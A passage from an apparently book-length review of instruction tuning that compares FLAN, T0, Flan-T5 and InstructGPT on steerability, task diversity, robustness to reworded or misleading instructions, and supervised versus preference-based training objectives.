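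By the same measure, the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 was fairly steerable on MMLU, where examples added only 2 points. It was much less steerable on BIG-Bench Hard, where examples added 13 points when it answered directly, though some of that gain may reflect the form of its answers.

A higher zero-shot score isn't proof of better steerability, because a model can improve on MMLU just by getting used to exam questions. The score is weak evidence of whether the model would obey an unusual request, such as to answer in exactly two sentences. Wei and Tay report that the untuned PaLM sometimes repeated the input or ignored the instruction, and that tuning made such errors less common. This is closer to what steerability means, but they give only examples and no error rate.

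Larger models don't necessarily follow instructions better on every kind of task. In *Evaluating the Robustness to Instructions of Large Language Models*, Ni, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested Flan-T5 on relation extraction, which means identifying how two things mentioned in a text are related. Performance improved with size only up to 3 billion parameters. The models were also less robust to changes in the instructions for this task than for question answering.

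### More clusters, datasets and prompts

Wei and colleagues first tested the effect of the number of tasks in 2021, using the same three held-out clusters as in the experiment on size. They trained on one cluster, then two, and so on up to seven, adding the clusters with the most datasets first. The average score on the held-out tasks rose with each addition except sentiment analysis, which contributed almost nothing. The score was still rising at seven clusters, which encouraged Google to collect many more tasks.

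The team added the clusters in one fixed order, so the results can't show which was the most useful. Sentiment analysis, for example, might have helped more if it had come first. Each new cluster also brought new datasets, so the team ran another experiment to separate the effect of more datasets from that of more clusters. They kept all seven clusters and used either one dataset from each or up to four. Using up to four improved the held-out average by almost 10%, so extra datasets helped even without new types of task.

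Extra templates helped much less. With one dataset per cluster, going from one template per dataset to ten had very little effect, and with four datasets per cluster it had none. Wei and colleagues found this striking and suggested that a model this large may not easily overfit to a single task.

Webson and colleagues got a different result with T0. Going from one prompt per dataset to an average of 5.7 raised the median score on 8 of 11 held-out datasets and made scores less sensitive to the wording of the test prompt on 7 of the 11. Their prompts came from 36 contributors who had been encouraged to vary their style, while FLAN's came from one team. FLAN's ten templates per dataset may have been too similar to help as much as T0's smaller but more varied set, although the models also differed.

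They also increased the number of training datasets from 39 to 49 and then to 55. The median score rose both times on all five inference datasets they tested. Sensitivity to wording, which also matters for steerability, fell on only one of the five after the first increase and on two after the second.

The largest mixture included sentence completion, which the original T0 had left out, so some of the improvement may come from that task's similarity to natural language inference rather than from the number of datasets.

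### From 8 tasks to 1,873

Longpre and colleagues repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. They tuned T5 at five sizes, from T5-Small (well under 100 million parameters) to the 11-billion-parameter version. For each size they trained on random selections of 8, 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 tasks, then on all 1,873. Every selection included the question-answering and inference tasks they used for the held-in score, so they could see how adding other tasks affected performance on these.

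Scores on held-in tasks rose, peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, so someone who cares about only a few known tasks would not want to train on all 1,800. Larger models peaked later and declined less. A plausible explanation for this pattern is that other tasks help up to a point, but each one also takes training time away from the held-in tasks.

On the held-out test, MMLU, scores kept rising roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of tasks. If $N$ is the number of tasks and $s$ is the score, this means:

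$$s(N)\approx a+b\log_2 N$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are constants for a given model. Doubling $N$ raises the score by $b$ whatever the starting value, so each additional task adds less as $N$ grows. Going from 8 tasks to 16 takes 8 new tasks, while the last doubling to reach 1,873 takes more than 900 for the same gain.

Going from 8 to 1,873 tasks means doubling the number of tasks almost eight times. If each doubling raised a model's score by 2 points (an invented figure), the total gain would be about 16 points. Gaining another 2 points would then require another 1,873 tasks, and gaining another 10 would require about 60,000 tasks in total.

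T5-Small was the only model whose held-out score peaked before the full set of tasks. This fits the capacity explanation, but at a far smaller model size than in 2021. T5-Base, with about 220 million parameters, was still improving at more than 1,800 tasks, so it seems unlikely that 40 tasks had used up the capacity of a model with 8 billion parameters.

Longpre and colleagues warn against assuming that the trend continues beyond 1,800 tasks. The formula treats all tasks as equal, but some nearly duplicate others or have poor data. They suspect that a model can be trained on too many tasks from one source, such as *Super-NaturalInstructions*.

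Their own results show that the raw number of tasks can't be what mattered most. Leaving *Super-NaturalInstructions* out of the equally weighted mixture removed about 85% of the tasks, a drop of 2.7 doublings, yet the MMLU score fell by only half a point and the held-in score rose by a point. The two experiments mixed the data differently, so the numbers don't have to match exactly.

### Later evidence on task diversity

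Later researchers have tried to separate the effect of the number of tasks from the effect of their variety. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) trained 480 small models on artificial tasks, varying the number of tasks from 4 to 2,048 and using an angle to control how far apart the tasks could be. Models trained on too few tasks did badly on anything new, and those trained on many similar tasks could handle only new tasks of the same sort. Models did well outside their training range only when their training tasks were both numerous and varied. These models are far simpler than Flan-T5, but the result fits the small loss from removing *Super-NaturalInstructions*.

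A larger collection is also more likely to contain a task closely related to the test task. *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) controls for this in experiments with 1 to 16 mathematical tasks. For example, when the test is finding a number's predecessor, the researchers train some models without the successor task and, in the largest set, without subtraction as well. They also train one version for twice as long, so that doubling the number of tasks doesn't halve the training on each. The Flan experiments had neither control, and the Flan data includes several tasks closely related to MMLU.

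The same question comes up in reinforcement learning. *Forge* (2026) trained language models on hard optimisation problems and tested them on other kinds of task. Training on ten types of problem, with less than a third as much data per type, gave an average score of 53.6, compared with 53.0 for three types. *Forge* calls this striking and concludes that diversity matters more than quantity. The 0.6-point difference is weak evidence for that, but it suggests that spreading the same effort over more tasks did no harm.

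Meanwhile, the number of available instructions has grown. *FineInstructions* (2026) uses about 18 million templates to turn pretraining documents into instructions and answers, and no template accounts for more than 0.09% of the resulting data. The number of different templates used grows in proportion to the number of documents to the power of 0.24, so doubling the documents adds only about 18% more templates. Many of the 18 million templates presumably describe much the same task in different words, so their number is hard to compare with Flan's 1,836 tasks.

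## Whether the models follow instructions or recognise task formats

A higher score on an unseen task could mean that instruction tuning taught a model to follow instructions, or that the model learned what benchmark questions and answers usually look like. For example, given two sentences and the options "yes" and "no", a model might decide whether the second sentence follows from the first without using the question.

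Learning to follow instructions and learning to recognise task formats would both raise benchmark scores, and a model may well do some of each. The difference matters when someone makes an unusual request, because a model that relies on familiar formats will tend to do a familiar task instead. Researchers have tried to tell the two apart by changing or removing the instructions and checking whether the answers change.

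### Training FLAN without instructions

Wei and colleagues fine-tuned two other versions of LaMDA-PT. In one, each training example had only an input and an output, such as "The dog runs." and "Le chien court.", with no mention of translation. In the other, the input started with the name of the task and dataset, as in "[Translation: WMT'14 to French] The dog runs."

The team tested both versions on four held-out clusters. They gave FLAN's instructions to the version trained on bare inputs, because the inputs alone would not have specified the task. They tested the version trained with names twice, once with instructions and once with names.

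| Training prompt | Test prompt | Inference | Reading comprehension | Closed-book questions | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions (FLAN) | Instructions | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| Bare inputs | Instructions | 50.5 | 58.2 | 25.5 | 15.0 | 37.3 |
| Dataset names | Instructions | 52.8 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 25.9 | 46.6 |
| Dataset names | Dataset names | 60.2 | 64.9 | 40.8 | 21.9 | 47.0 |

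The untuned LaMDA-PT averages about 38.5 on the same four clusters with GPT-3's prompts, so training on many tasks with only inputs and outputs gave no overall benefit.

The bare version had other disadvantages, though. It was trained without instructions but tested with them, and its training data was ambiguous. An English sentence could require a French translation, a German one or a summary, and the model could not reliably determine which. The version that used dataset names in both training and testing avoided these problems and still scored 8 points less than FLAN. That gap is better evidence that instructions helped.

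The comparison doesn't settle whether FLAN follows instructions or recognises task formats, because it tests full-sentence instructions against labels like "Translation: WMT'14 to French", which is already a short instruction. The same team also wrote both the training and test instructions, so some of the 8-point difference could come from familiar phrasing.

On inference, the version with dataset names averaged 60.2%, against 56.2% for FLAN with instructions. Nearly all of this difference comes from CommitmentBank, where the version with names scored 83.9% and FLAN averaged 64.1%, a gap of about 11 of the 56 questions. FLAN's best template also scored 83.9%. On the other four inference datasets, both versions average about 54%. Names and instructions therefore worked about equally well for inference, and the advantage of instructions came from the other three clusters.

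### How much the wording mattered to FLAN

Using ten templates per dataset helped barely more than using one, which suggests that FLAN wasn't just memorising particular sentences, although the test templates were similar in style to the training ones.

A model that understands an instruction should also give much the same answers when the wording changes. FLAN did so on Yelp reviews, where it averaged 97.8% with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points across templates. But the standard deviation was 14.7 points on CommitmentBank, 10.6 on WNLI and 7.9 on RTE, which are all inference datasets, and 6.8 on QQP, where the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing.

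One possible reason is that a restaurant review makes the likely question fairly obvious. A pair of sentences could be a test of inference, paraphrase or grammar, so the model has to rely more on the prompt to tell which task is meant.

### Simple requests that FLAN got right and wrong

FLAN could carry out some requests that look nothing like a benchmark task. Wei and colleagues gave it a sentence about John reading their paper and told it to change the verb to "eat" and the subject to Noam Chomsky. FLAN wrote that Noam Chomsky is eating the paper. That sentence is so unlikely that the model must have used the content of the instruction.

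However, FLAN failed when asked for the second word of a sentence. This failure is hard to interpret, because a model that processes text as tokens could understand the request and still be bad at counting words. GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, had also done poorly on this kind of task.

Another failure looks more like a confusion of formats. When the team asked FLAN to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question into Danish instead. FLAN's training data included eight translation datasets, in which the name of a language usually signalled a translation task. Danish was not one of the languages in those datasets, so FLAN had apparently identified the right language but performed the wrong task. In another example, FLAN did answer a question in a different language when asked. These examples were selected, so they can't show how often FLAN made the mistake.

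### Instructions in new words

A more systematic test is to have other people write the instructions. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, collected 319 instructions from 36 graduate students who worked on language processing. They compared these with instructions from each model's training data, using MMLU and 14 tasks from BIG-Bench Lite, a smaller version of the BIG-Bench benchmark. One of the models was Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA tuned on answers from an OpenAI model.

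| Model | Familiar instructions | New instructions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3 billion parameters | 57.3 | 54.2 | 3.1 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | 61.4 | 59.2 | 2.2 |
| T0++, 11 billion | 52.6 | 49.8 | 2.8 |
| Alpaca, 7 billion | 44.1 | 38.5 | 5.6 |
| Alpaca, 13 billion | 49.1 | 43.9 | 5.2 |

The paper's introduction gives a drop of 6.9 points for the larger Flan-T5, but its detailed results give 2.2, and the scores for the separate groups of tasks agree with the smaller number. A loss of 2 points is fairly mild. The variation between instructions is a bigger problem for users, because someone who writes a single prompt could easily choose one that scores below average. This model's standard deviation rose from 2.1 points with familiar instructions to 5.2 with new ones, and from 1.8 to 8.5 on the question-answering tasks in BIG-Bench Lite.

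On MMLU, the same model lost only half a point. The students had written general instructions for multiple-choice questions, and Sun and colleagues found that the model's internal representations of these instructions were close to its representations of instructions from training. Larger models were not clearly more robust, since the performance gap between familiar and new instructions did not shrink as Flan-T5 grew from 80 million to 11 billion parameters.

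In a second experiment, on seven BIG-Bench datasets, the researchers gave the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 familiar instructions for the wrong task. On average, the model did better with these than with correct instructions in new wording. This is the paper's most striking evidence that the model relied on familiarity. But the wrong instructions called for the same form of answer as the right ones, and the question itself may have made the task clear. The newly worded instructions, which students wrote, may also have been worse written. A good check would be to train two models on different sets of instructions and test each model on both sets.

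Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, looked for a similar problem in newer models. They suspected that a model can learn to associate a topic with a grammatical pattern. In their opening example, a model answers "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same grammatical pattern as "Where is Paris located?"

To test this, they fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open models, on 21,606 examples in which each type of fact had its own sentence pattern. The 13-billion-parameter model got 94% right with the original wording and 93% when they replaced key words with their opposites, but only 40% when they used the pattern for a different type of fact. It got 13% right with random words in the usual pattern. The grammatical pattern clearly mattered, but unlike in the Paris example, it usually wasn't enough by itself.

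They also tested models on part of the Flan 2022 collection. On e-SNLI, an inference dataset with three possible answers, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 84% when they replaced words in the instructions with synonyms and 72% when they rephrased the instructions completely. It still scored 60% when they replaced the instructions with random words in the same grammatical pattern, compared with about 33% for guessing. Llama 4 could therefore often identify the task without a meaningful instruction.

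Their results for tweet sentiment are harder to trust. Llama 4 scored 33% with synonyms and 83% with random words, which makes little sense unless they used very few prompts. OLMo-2 with 7 billion parameters scored 85% with synonyms, but 48% with templates they classed as belonging to a different subject. They had used the model's own scores to estimate which templates belonged to which subject, so the method itself produced some of that drop.

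### How much a model can gain from the answer format

In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) removed most of the meaning from the instructions before training. They trained a T5 with 770 million parameters on 756 tasks from *Super-NaturalInstructions*, which has long task definitions, and tested it on 119 others.

One of these tasks gives a story with two possible middle sentences and asks which makes the story implausible. Kung and Peng reduced its definition to "Label: 1. Label: 2." For most free-text tasks, they removed the definition. A model trained and tested with these stripped-down definitions scored almost the same as one trained and tested with the full versions.

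This seems to contradict FLAN's results, but the prompts also contained two solved examples, which would often show what the task was, while FLAN had only the instruction. Kung and Peng also got a similar result with the 3-billion-parameter T0, whose prompts normally have no solved examples. It scored 61.9 with full prompts and 60.7 with stripped-down ones. However, T0's test tasks all involve choosing from a fixed set of answers, so the question and the labels could still reveal the task.

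Alpaca, which had not trained on this dataset, gave a different result. Removing the definitions at test time lowered its score on free-text tasks from 44.4 to 34.8 ROUGE-L, but its classification score fell only from 45.1% to 41.7%. A classification question often makes sense without its instruction, while a free-text task is much harder to guess.

Kung and Peng also calculated what a model could score by guessing among the permitted answers. If classification task $t$ has $k_t$ possible labels and there are $T$ tasks, the expected average accuracy is:

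$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{k_t}$$

Guessing at random among the valid labels scored 42.6% on average across the classification tasks, with a two-label task contributing 50% and a three-label task 33%. The untuned T5 scored 12.8%, because only 27% of its answers were valid labels. After training on one example from each task, it gave a valid label 97% of the time and scored 43%, about the same as guessing. With 200 examples per task, it scored 52%. A model could have gained about 30 of those roughly 39 points just by learning to answer with a valid label.

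This is a serious problem for any comparison in which the untuned model loses points for the form of its answers. But it can't explain all the gains from instruction tuning. For example, FLAN scored 77.4% on OpenbookQA, where guessing would get 25%.

Flan-T5 also did much better than guessing on a task far from the usual benchmarks. Vrolijk and Graus (2023), in *Enhancing PLM Performance on Labour Market Tasks via Instruction-based Finetuning and Prompt-tuning*, asked models whether a description matched a job or skill, with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. The 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 scored 83.4 on F1, which combines precision and recall, and the untuned T5 scored 33.8. If they averaged F1 over the two answers, a model that always gave the same answer would score 33.3. Flan-T5 must have used the descriptions to do so well, although it was very familiar with yes/no questions.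 On a fill-in-the-blank task about types of entity and the relations between them, it did slightly worse than T5, at 44.5 against 48.1.

### Irrelevant and misleading instructions

Another approach is to give the model an instruction that has nothing to do with the task and see whether its answers change. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, wrote more than 30 templates for natural language inference. Some gave proper instructions, some gave instructions for a different task, and some put an irrelevant sentence between the premise and the hypothesis. They chose this task because T0, one of the models they tested, had not been trained on it.

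On RTE with no solved examples, the 3-billion-parameter T0 did about as well with misleading or irrelevant templates as with proper ones. The 11-billion-parameter version did better with proper instructions than with irrelevant or very misleading ones. T0++, which had trained on more datasets, did significantly better with proper instructions than with any other type. Larger size and more training data seem to have helped the models respond to the meaning of instructions.

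Even so, T0++ scored 78% when the template contained the question "Is that grammatically correct?", the same as with a proper instruction. All the sentences in RTE are grammatical, so a model that answered the question would have said "yes" every time and scored 52.7%. T0++ also scored 72% with an irrelevant remark about word endings in Middle English. The templates still had some effect, since the models did worse when Webson and Pavlick put the two sentences together with no text between them.

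Webson and Pavlick had assumed that people would do badly with irrelevant instructions. They and two co-authors later tested this in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023). Each participant saw one test question, so they couldn't work out the task from earlier ones. When the instruction was the remark about Middle English, people scored 79% on inference and the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 scored 83%. It therefore seems sensible to guess that the task is inference when the instruction is useless.

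People behaved very differently when the instruction clearly asked for a task other than inference. For these questions, the researchers chose examples where the requested task and inference had opposite answers. One passage says that a male rabbit is a buck and a female rabbit is a doe. Participants were asked whether the passage shares many words with the sentence "A female rabbit is called a buck". The answer is "yes", but someone doing inference would say "no".

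People usually did the task in the instruction, while T0++ and Flan-T5 tended to do inference anyway. When the instruction asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, people never gave the inference answer, but Flan-T5 gave it on three of the five examples. Flan-T5 had been trained on both paraphrase and inference. This is good evidence that it sometimes did the wrong task even when the request was clear, although five examples are too few to show reliably how often.

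The June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered more like people overall, but it gave the inference answer on all five paraphrase examples. Webson, Loo and colleagues suggest that RLHF, better data or more pretraining might explain why it did better than the other models. OpenAI had published too little about GPT-4 for them to tell which.

### Examples with the labels swapped

Flan-PaLM had a related difficulty with examples that contradicted what it had learned in training. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, gave models 16 solved examples for each possible answer and swapped the labels. In a sentiment task, every positive review was labelled "negative" and every negative review "positive". The researchers scored the answers against the original labels, so a low score meant that the model had followed the examples. A model that normally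 gets 80% right would score 20% if it swapped all its answers.

With all the labels swapped, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, while Flan-PaLM's never fell below the 50% expected from guessing. Instruction tuning had made the model less likely to use "positive" to mean "negative", even when given many examples that did so.

Flan-PaLM could still learn from examples. When Lu and colleagues replaced the labels with meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar", it did better than PaLM. The gain was largest for the 8-billion-parameter model, at 9.6 points. Flan-PaLM could learn a meaning for a word that had no relevant one, but had trouble replacing a meaning the word already had.

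The prompt never said that the labels were swapped, so the experiment doesn't directly test whether the model follows instructions. A person might reasonably take the swapped labels for mistakes. A better test would state the swap in words and check whether the model followed it.

Flan-PaLM's difficulty with swapped labels seems to come from its training data rather than from fine-tuning itself. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) trained Flan-PaLM further on examples that used arbitrary symbols as labels. This training included no swapped labels, but it improved the model's ability to follow them by 26.5% at 8 billion parameters and 34.0% at 540 billion. The models then followed swapped labels about as well as the original PaLM, or better. Labels in Flan's ordinary data nearly always have their usual meanings, so the original training did little to teach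 the model that a prompt might redefine them.

### What the model may already know from pretraining

Learning a format and following instructions may be less opposed than these experiments suggest. Hewitt (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, reports that a pretrained model can learn to follow instructions by training on answers alone. Training on a narrow set of instructions and answers, such as requests for poems, also made a model follow very different requests, such as one for a recipe.

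Hewitt even got a pretrained model to follow instructions without fine-tuning it, by combining it with a small set of handwritten rules. The method multiplies the two probabilities for each possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$p(y\mid x)\propto p_{\text{pretrained}}(y\mid x)\;p_{\text{rules}}(y\mid x)$$

The rules make some kinds of text more or less likely, while the pretrained model connects the request to the answer. If the model can already do this after pretraining, tuning may mostly teach it what an answer should look like, and it can still use the meaning of the instruction. Kung and Peng acknowledge that pretrained models may already understand instructions to some degree and that their experiments did not examine this.

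FLAN's bare-input experiment seems to conflict with Hewitt's result, since training without instructions gave no overall gain. But that version was still trained on the inputs and had to infer the task from each one. This may have taught it to rely on the input and ignore instructions, which training on answers alone would not do. The pretraining data for Hewitt's models may also have contained more instructions and answers than LaMDA-PT's did in 2021.

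## Open-ended requests and the comparison with InstructGPT

Most of the tests described so far have right answers. People also ask assistants for stories, letters and ideas, where two good answers may share few words, and benchmark scores are a poor guide to how well a model handles these requests. In early 2022, OpenAI compared several models on such requests, including one it had trained on Google's FLAN data.

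### OpenAI's test of the FLAN data

Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from the 2021 FLAN datasets, probably close to the number Google used. They fine-tuned another copy on T0's data. They gave both models and InstructGPT the same prompts from customers of OpenAI's API, and contractors from a team of about 40 judged the answers. No customer had prompts in both the training data and the test.

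The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the FLAN-tuned GPT-3 in 78% of comparisons (±4 points), and to those of the T0-tuned version in 79%. The table lists the models, all with 175 billion parameters, from worst to best. The last column shows how often each one beat the model that OpenAI had trained on demonstrations.

| Model | What OpenAI added to GPT-3 | Win rate against the demonstration model |
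|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Nothing | – |
| GPT-3 with a prefix | A few-shot text in front of each request | – |
| GPT-3 tuned on FLAN | About 1 million examples | 29.8% |
| GPT-3 tuned on demonstrations | Answers that people wrote for about 13,000 prompts | 50% by definition |
| InstructGPT | Demonstrations, then RLHF | 73.4% |

Fine-tuning GPT-3 on a million FLAN examples improved its answers to these requests about as much as adding a prefix to the prompt, according to contractors who rated the answers from 1 to 7. Two of the researchers had found the prefix in a small contest in which each spent an hour trying out ideas on GPT-3.

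### How much of the gap demonstrations closed

OpenAI trained the demonstration model by supervised fine-tuning, as Google had trained FLAN. The main difference was the data, and OpenAI's dataset was much smaller. Even with 16 passes over the 13,000 prompts, the model trained on only about 208,000 examples, counting repeats, a fifth as many as the FLAN version.

Ouyang and colleagues call the FLAN version "slightly worse" than the demonstration model, but a win rate of 29.8% means that it lost about 70% of the comparisons. That is nearly as lopsided as InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate over the same demonstration model. A common way to put such results on one scale is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength $s$ and assumes that:

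$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}$$

If the demonstration model is assigned a strength of 0, the win rates imply strengths of −0.86 for the FLAN version and 1.02 for InstructGPT. Better-suited demonstrations would then explain a little under half of the gap between FLAN and InstructGPT, and RLHF would explain the rest. The scale is only approximate, because it predicts that InstructGPT would beat the FLAN version 87% of the time, but it actually won 78%. Still, RLHF alone clearly doesn't explain the 78% win rate.

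Preference data had some influence on the demonstration model, because OpenAI saved several versions during training and kept the one whose answers scored highest on its reward model, which was trained on people's rankings. OpenAI chose the FLAN version and the GPT-3 prefix the same way, so this gave the demonstration model no advantage over them. Picking one version from a training run is also a much weaker use of preferences than RLHF.

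Preference data did affect when to stop training, though. After one pass over the demonstrations, the model's loss on unseen demonstrations began to rise, which is usually the sign to stop, but its reward scores and human ratings kept improving with further training. A team without preference data might have stopped too early and concluded that demonstrations were less useful than they are.

### What customers asked for

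OpenAI's contractors sorted a large sample of customers' prompts by type. The last column of the table roughly matches these types to the task clusters in the 2021 FLAN data.

| Type of request | Share of prompts | Closest FLAN cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Generation, such as writing a story | 45.6% | Structured data to text (4 datasets) |
| Questions without a passage | 12.4% | Closed-book question answering (3) |
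| Brainstorming | 11.2% | None |
| Chat | 8.4% | None |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | None |
| Summarisation | 4.2% | Summarisation (11) |
| Classification | 3.5% | Sentiment, inference and paraphrase (15) |
| Questions about a passage | 2.6% | Reading comprehension (5) |
| Extracting information | 1.9% | None |
| Other | 3.5% | – |

Generation and brainstorming make up about 57% of InstructGPT's prompts, while classification and question answering make up about 18%. Sample requests include a short story in which a bear goes to the beach and befriends a seal, and five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for one's career. FLAN's training included a little free writing through reversed templates, such as instructions to write a negative film review, but no task in its clusters closely resembles the request for career ideas.

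Ouyang and colleagues think this mismatch is the main reason FLAN did badly. Researchers build public datasets around tasks that a program can score, but customers mostly want other things. They also blame the narrow range of inputs in such datasets. Both explanations seem right. If so, the FLAN version should have come much closer to InstructGPT on the 18% of requests that resemble its training data, which would be easy to check.

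### OpenAI's home advantage

The comparison favoured OpenAI's own models in several ways. The prompts came mostly from people trying out early versions of InstructGPT, and both the demonstration model and InstructGPT had trained on prompts from the same source. No customer's prompts were in both the training and test sets, which kept the models from being tested on requests they had already seen, but the two sets were still very similar. For most of the project, OpenAI also picked its API users from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, which biased the group towards people in the company's networks.

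The judges also came from the team of contractors that had written demonstrations and ranked answers for InstructGPT's training data. To check whether this mattered, OpenAI hired other contractors who had produced no training data. These contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often. Contractors on the original team agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so a 78% preference is a strong result for judgments this subjective.

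The advantage reversed on the benchmarks FLAN was built around. RLHF lowered GPT-3's scores on reading comprehension and translation, an effect Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". They reduced the losses by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the RLHF stage, but InstructGPT still did worse than GPT-3 on translation and on two reading comprehension datasets. They suggest that the broadest instruction-following model would train on both FLAN's kind of data and InstructGPT's.

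OpenAI's experiment therefore mostly compares two sets of training data on requests that resemble one of them. The base model was GPT-3, not a Google model, and the FLAN data was the 2021 version, without the dialogue, code and explanations that Google added a year later.

### The 2022 data against dialogue data

In *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), Wang, Ivison and colleagues tested how well models trained on Flan 2022 data handle open-ended requests. They fine-tuned the same base model, Meta's LLaMA, separately on a dozen datasets, including a sample of 100,000 examples from Flan 2022.

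They measured open-ended performance with AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions. GPT-4 compares each answer with one from Davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, and picks the better one. These are some of the results for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA:

| Training data | Average length of training answers | MMLU | School maths | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42.3 | 14.5 | – |
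| Flan 2022 | 31 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 3.2% |
| Dolly | 91 | 45.6 | 18.0 | 13.7% |
| Open Assistant | 213 | 43.3 | 15.0 | 58.1% |
| ShareGPT | 358 | 49.3 | 27.0 | 70.5% |
| Flan, explanations, Dolly and Open Assistant | – | 50.2 | 38.5 | 35.0% |

Dolly and Open Assistant consist of requests and answers that people wrote for those datasets. ShareGPT is a collection of conversations that users had with chatbots and shared.

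Flan gave the best MMLU score of all twelve datasets and the lowest AlpacaEval win rate. A larger sample of Flan data would probably not have raised the win rate much, since Open Assistant's was far higher with only about 35,000 examples.

Open Assistant is the most useful dataset for judging supervised training because people wrote its answers. ShareGPT's answers came from ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, so a model that imitates them benefits indirectly from people's preferences. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on Open Assistant still beat Davinci-003 in 58% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, though the test favoured it somewhat because 188 of the 805 instructions came from Open Assistant's own evaluation set.

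A bigger problem is that GPT-4, the judge, may reward length for its own sake. Across the datasets, the win rate had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of different tokens in a model's answers, though longer and more varied answers may really be better for open-ended requests. Flan's training answers were about a seventh as long as Open Assistant's, so a model trained on them would do badly in either case.

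Wang, Ivison and colleagues also asked 18 people to judge answers to 332 instructions. In one comparison, the answers came from a 65-billion-parameter model trained on the mixture in the last row of the table and a 7-billion-parameter model whose training data also included answers from OpenAI's models. The judges more often preferred the small model's answer when they saw the two side by side. But when they judged answers one at a time, they more often found the large model's acceptable, meaning it did what the request asked without significant errors or repetition.

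Even so, the judge's preferences alone can't explain a win rate as low as 3.2%. Tuning on Flan also improved safety less than tuning on the dialogue data. On prompts designed to draw out hateful text, the untuned 13-billion-parameter LLaMA produced it 83% of the time, the Flan version 61% and the Open Assistant version 5%.

### Flan-PaLM on open-ended prompts

Google tested Flan-PaLM on open-ended requests. According to The Decoder's news report *Fine-tuning with instructions*, 20 people compared its answers with those of the untuned PaLM and preferred Flan-PaLM's nearly 80% of the time. The prompts covered creativity, reasoning about context and especially complex reasoning. Longpre and colleagues say that instruction tuning without human feedback shows "great promise" on open-ended tasks, and that how far it can go is an open question.

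A win over PaLM is weak evidence that a model is a good assistant, because an untuned model often doesn't attempt the request. OpenAI's FLAN-tuned GPT-3 also did better than plain GPT-3, but it lost to InstructGPT 78% of the time.

The size of the win also depends on how the untuned model is prompted. InstructGPT beat plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, but in only 71% when GPT-3 had the few-shot prefix. Flan-PaLM's figure of nearly 80% falls between these, but the models, prompts and judges were all different, so only a direct comparison on the same requests could show whether Flan-PaLM matches InstructGPT. Clinicians later judged Flan-PaLM's long answers in more detail, but only on medical questions.

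### One target and many acceptable answers

The poor results on open-ended requests may come from the training objective as well as the data. In *Human-AI Alignment*, a lecture at the Swiss university EPFL, Gulcehre contrasts the prompt "2 + 3?", which has a single correct answer, with a request for a letter from Santa Claus that gently tells a five-year-old that Santa isn't real. There are countless good letters, but a supervised dataset typically contains only one.

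Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that only three letters are possible. Two models give them these invented probabilities:

| Letter | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The kind letter in the dataset | 20% | 20% |
| Another kind letter | 70% | 10% |
| A blunt letter that would upset the child | 10% | 70% |

The supervised loss depends only on the probability a model assigns to the letter in the dataset. Both models assign it a probability of 0.2, so both have a loss of $-\ln 0.2\approx 1.61$, although Model 1 writes a kind letter 90% of the time and Model 2 only 30%.

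RLHF scores the letters that a model actually writes. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, training maximises:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The second term penalizes moving away from the supervised model $p_{\text{SFT}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If a kind letter scores 1 and a blunt one 0, Model 1 has an average reward of 0.9 and Model 2 has 0.3. The reward model can also learn that two different letters are equally good, because people will choose each about half the time.

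A later method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses the comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) presents the DPO objective alongside the supervised one.

 For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the DPO loss in that paper comes to:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

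Here $\sigma$ is the function that turns a difference in strength into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry formula, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training. In this example, the second kind letter is the preferred answer and the blunt one is the rejected answer. If $\beta$ is 1 and $p_{\text{ref}}$ gives both letters the same probability, the loss on this single comparison is 0.13 for Model 1 and 2.08 for Model 2, even though the two models had the same supervised loss.

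The same thing happens with individual words. *Lecture 7* (Yang, 2026), from a Stanford course on language processing, uses the sentence "Avatar is a fantasy TV show". Replacing "fantasy" with "adventure" would be a small mistake and replacing it with "musical" a serious one, but the loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to "fantasy".

### Does this matter in practice?

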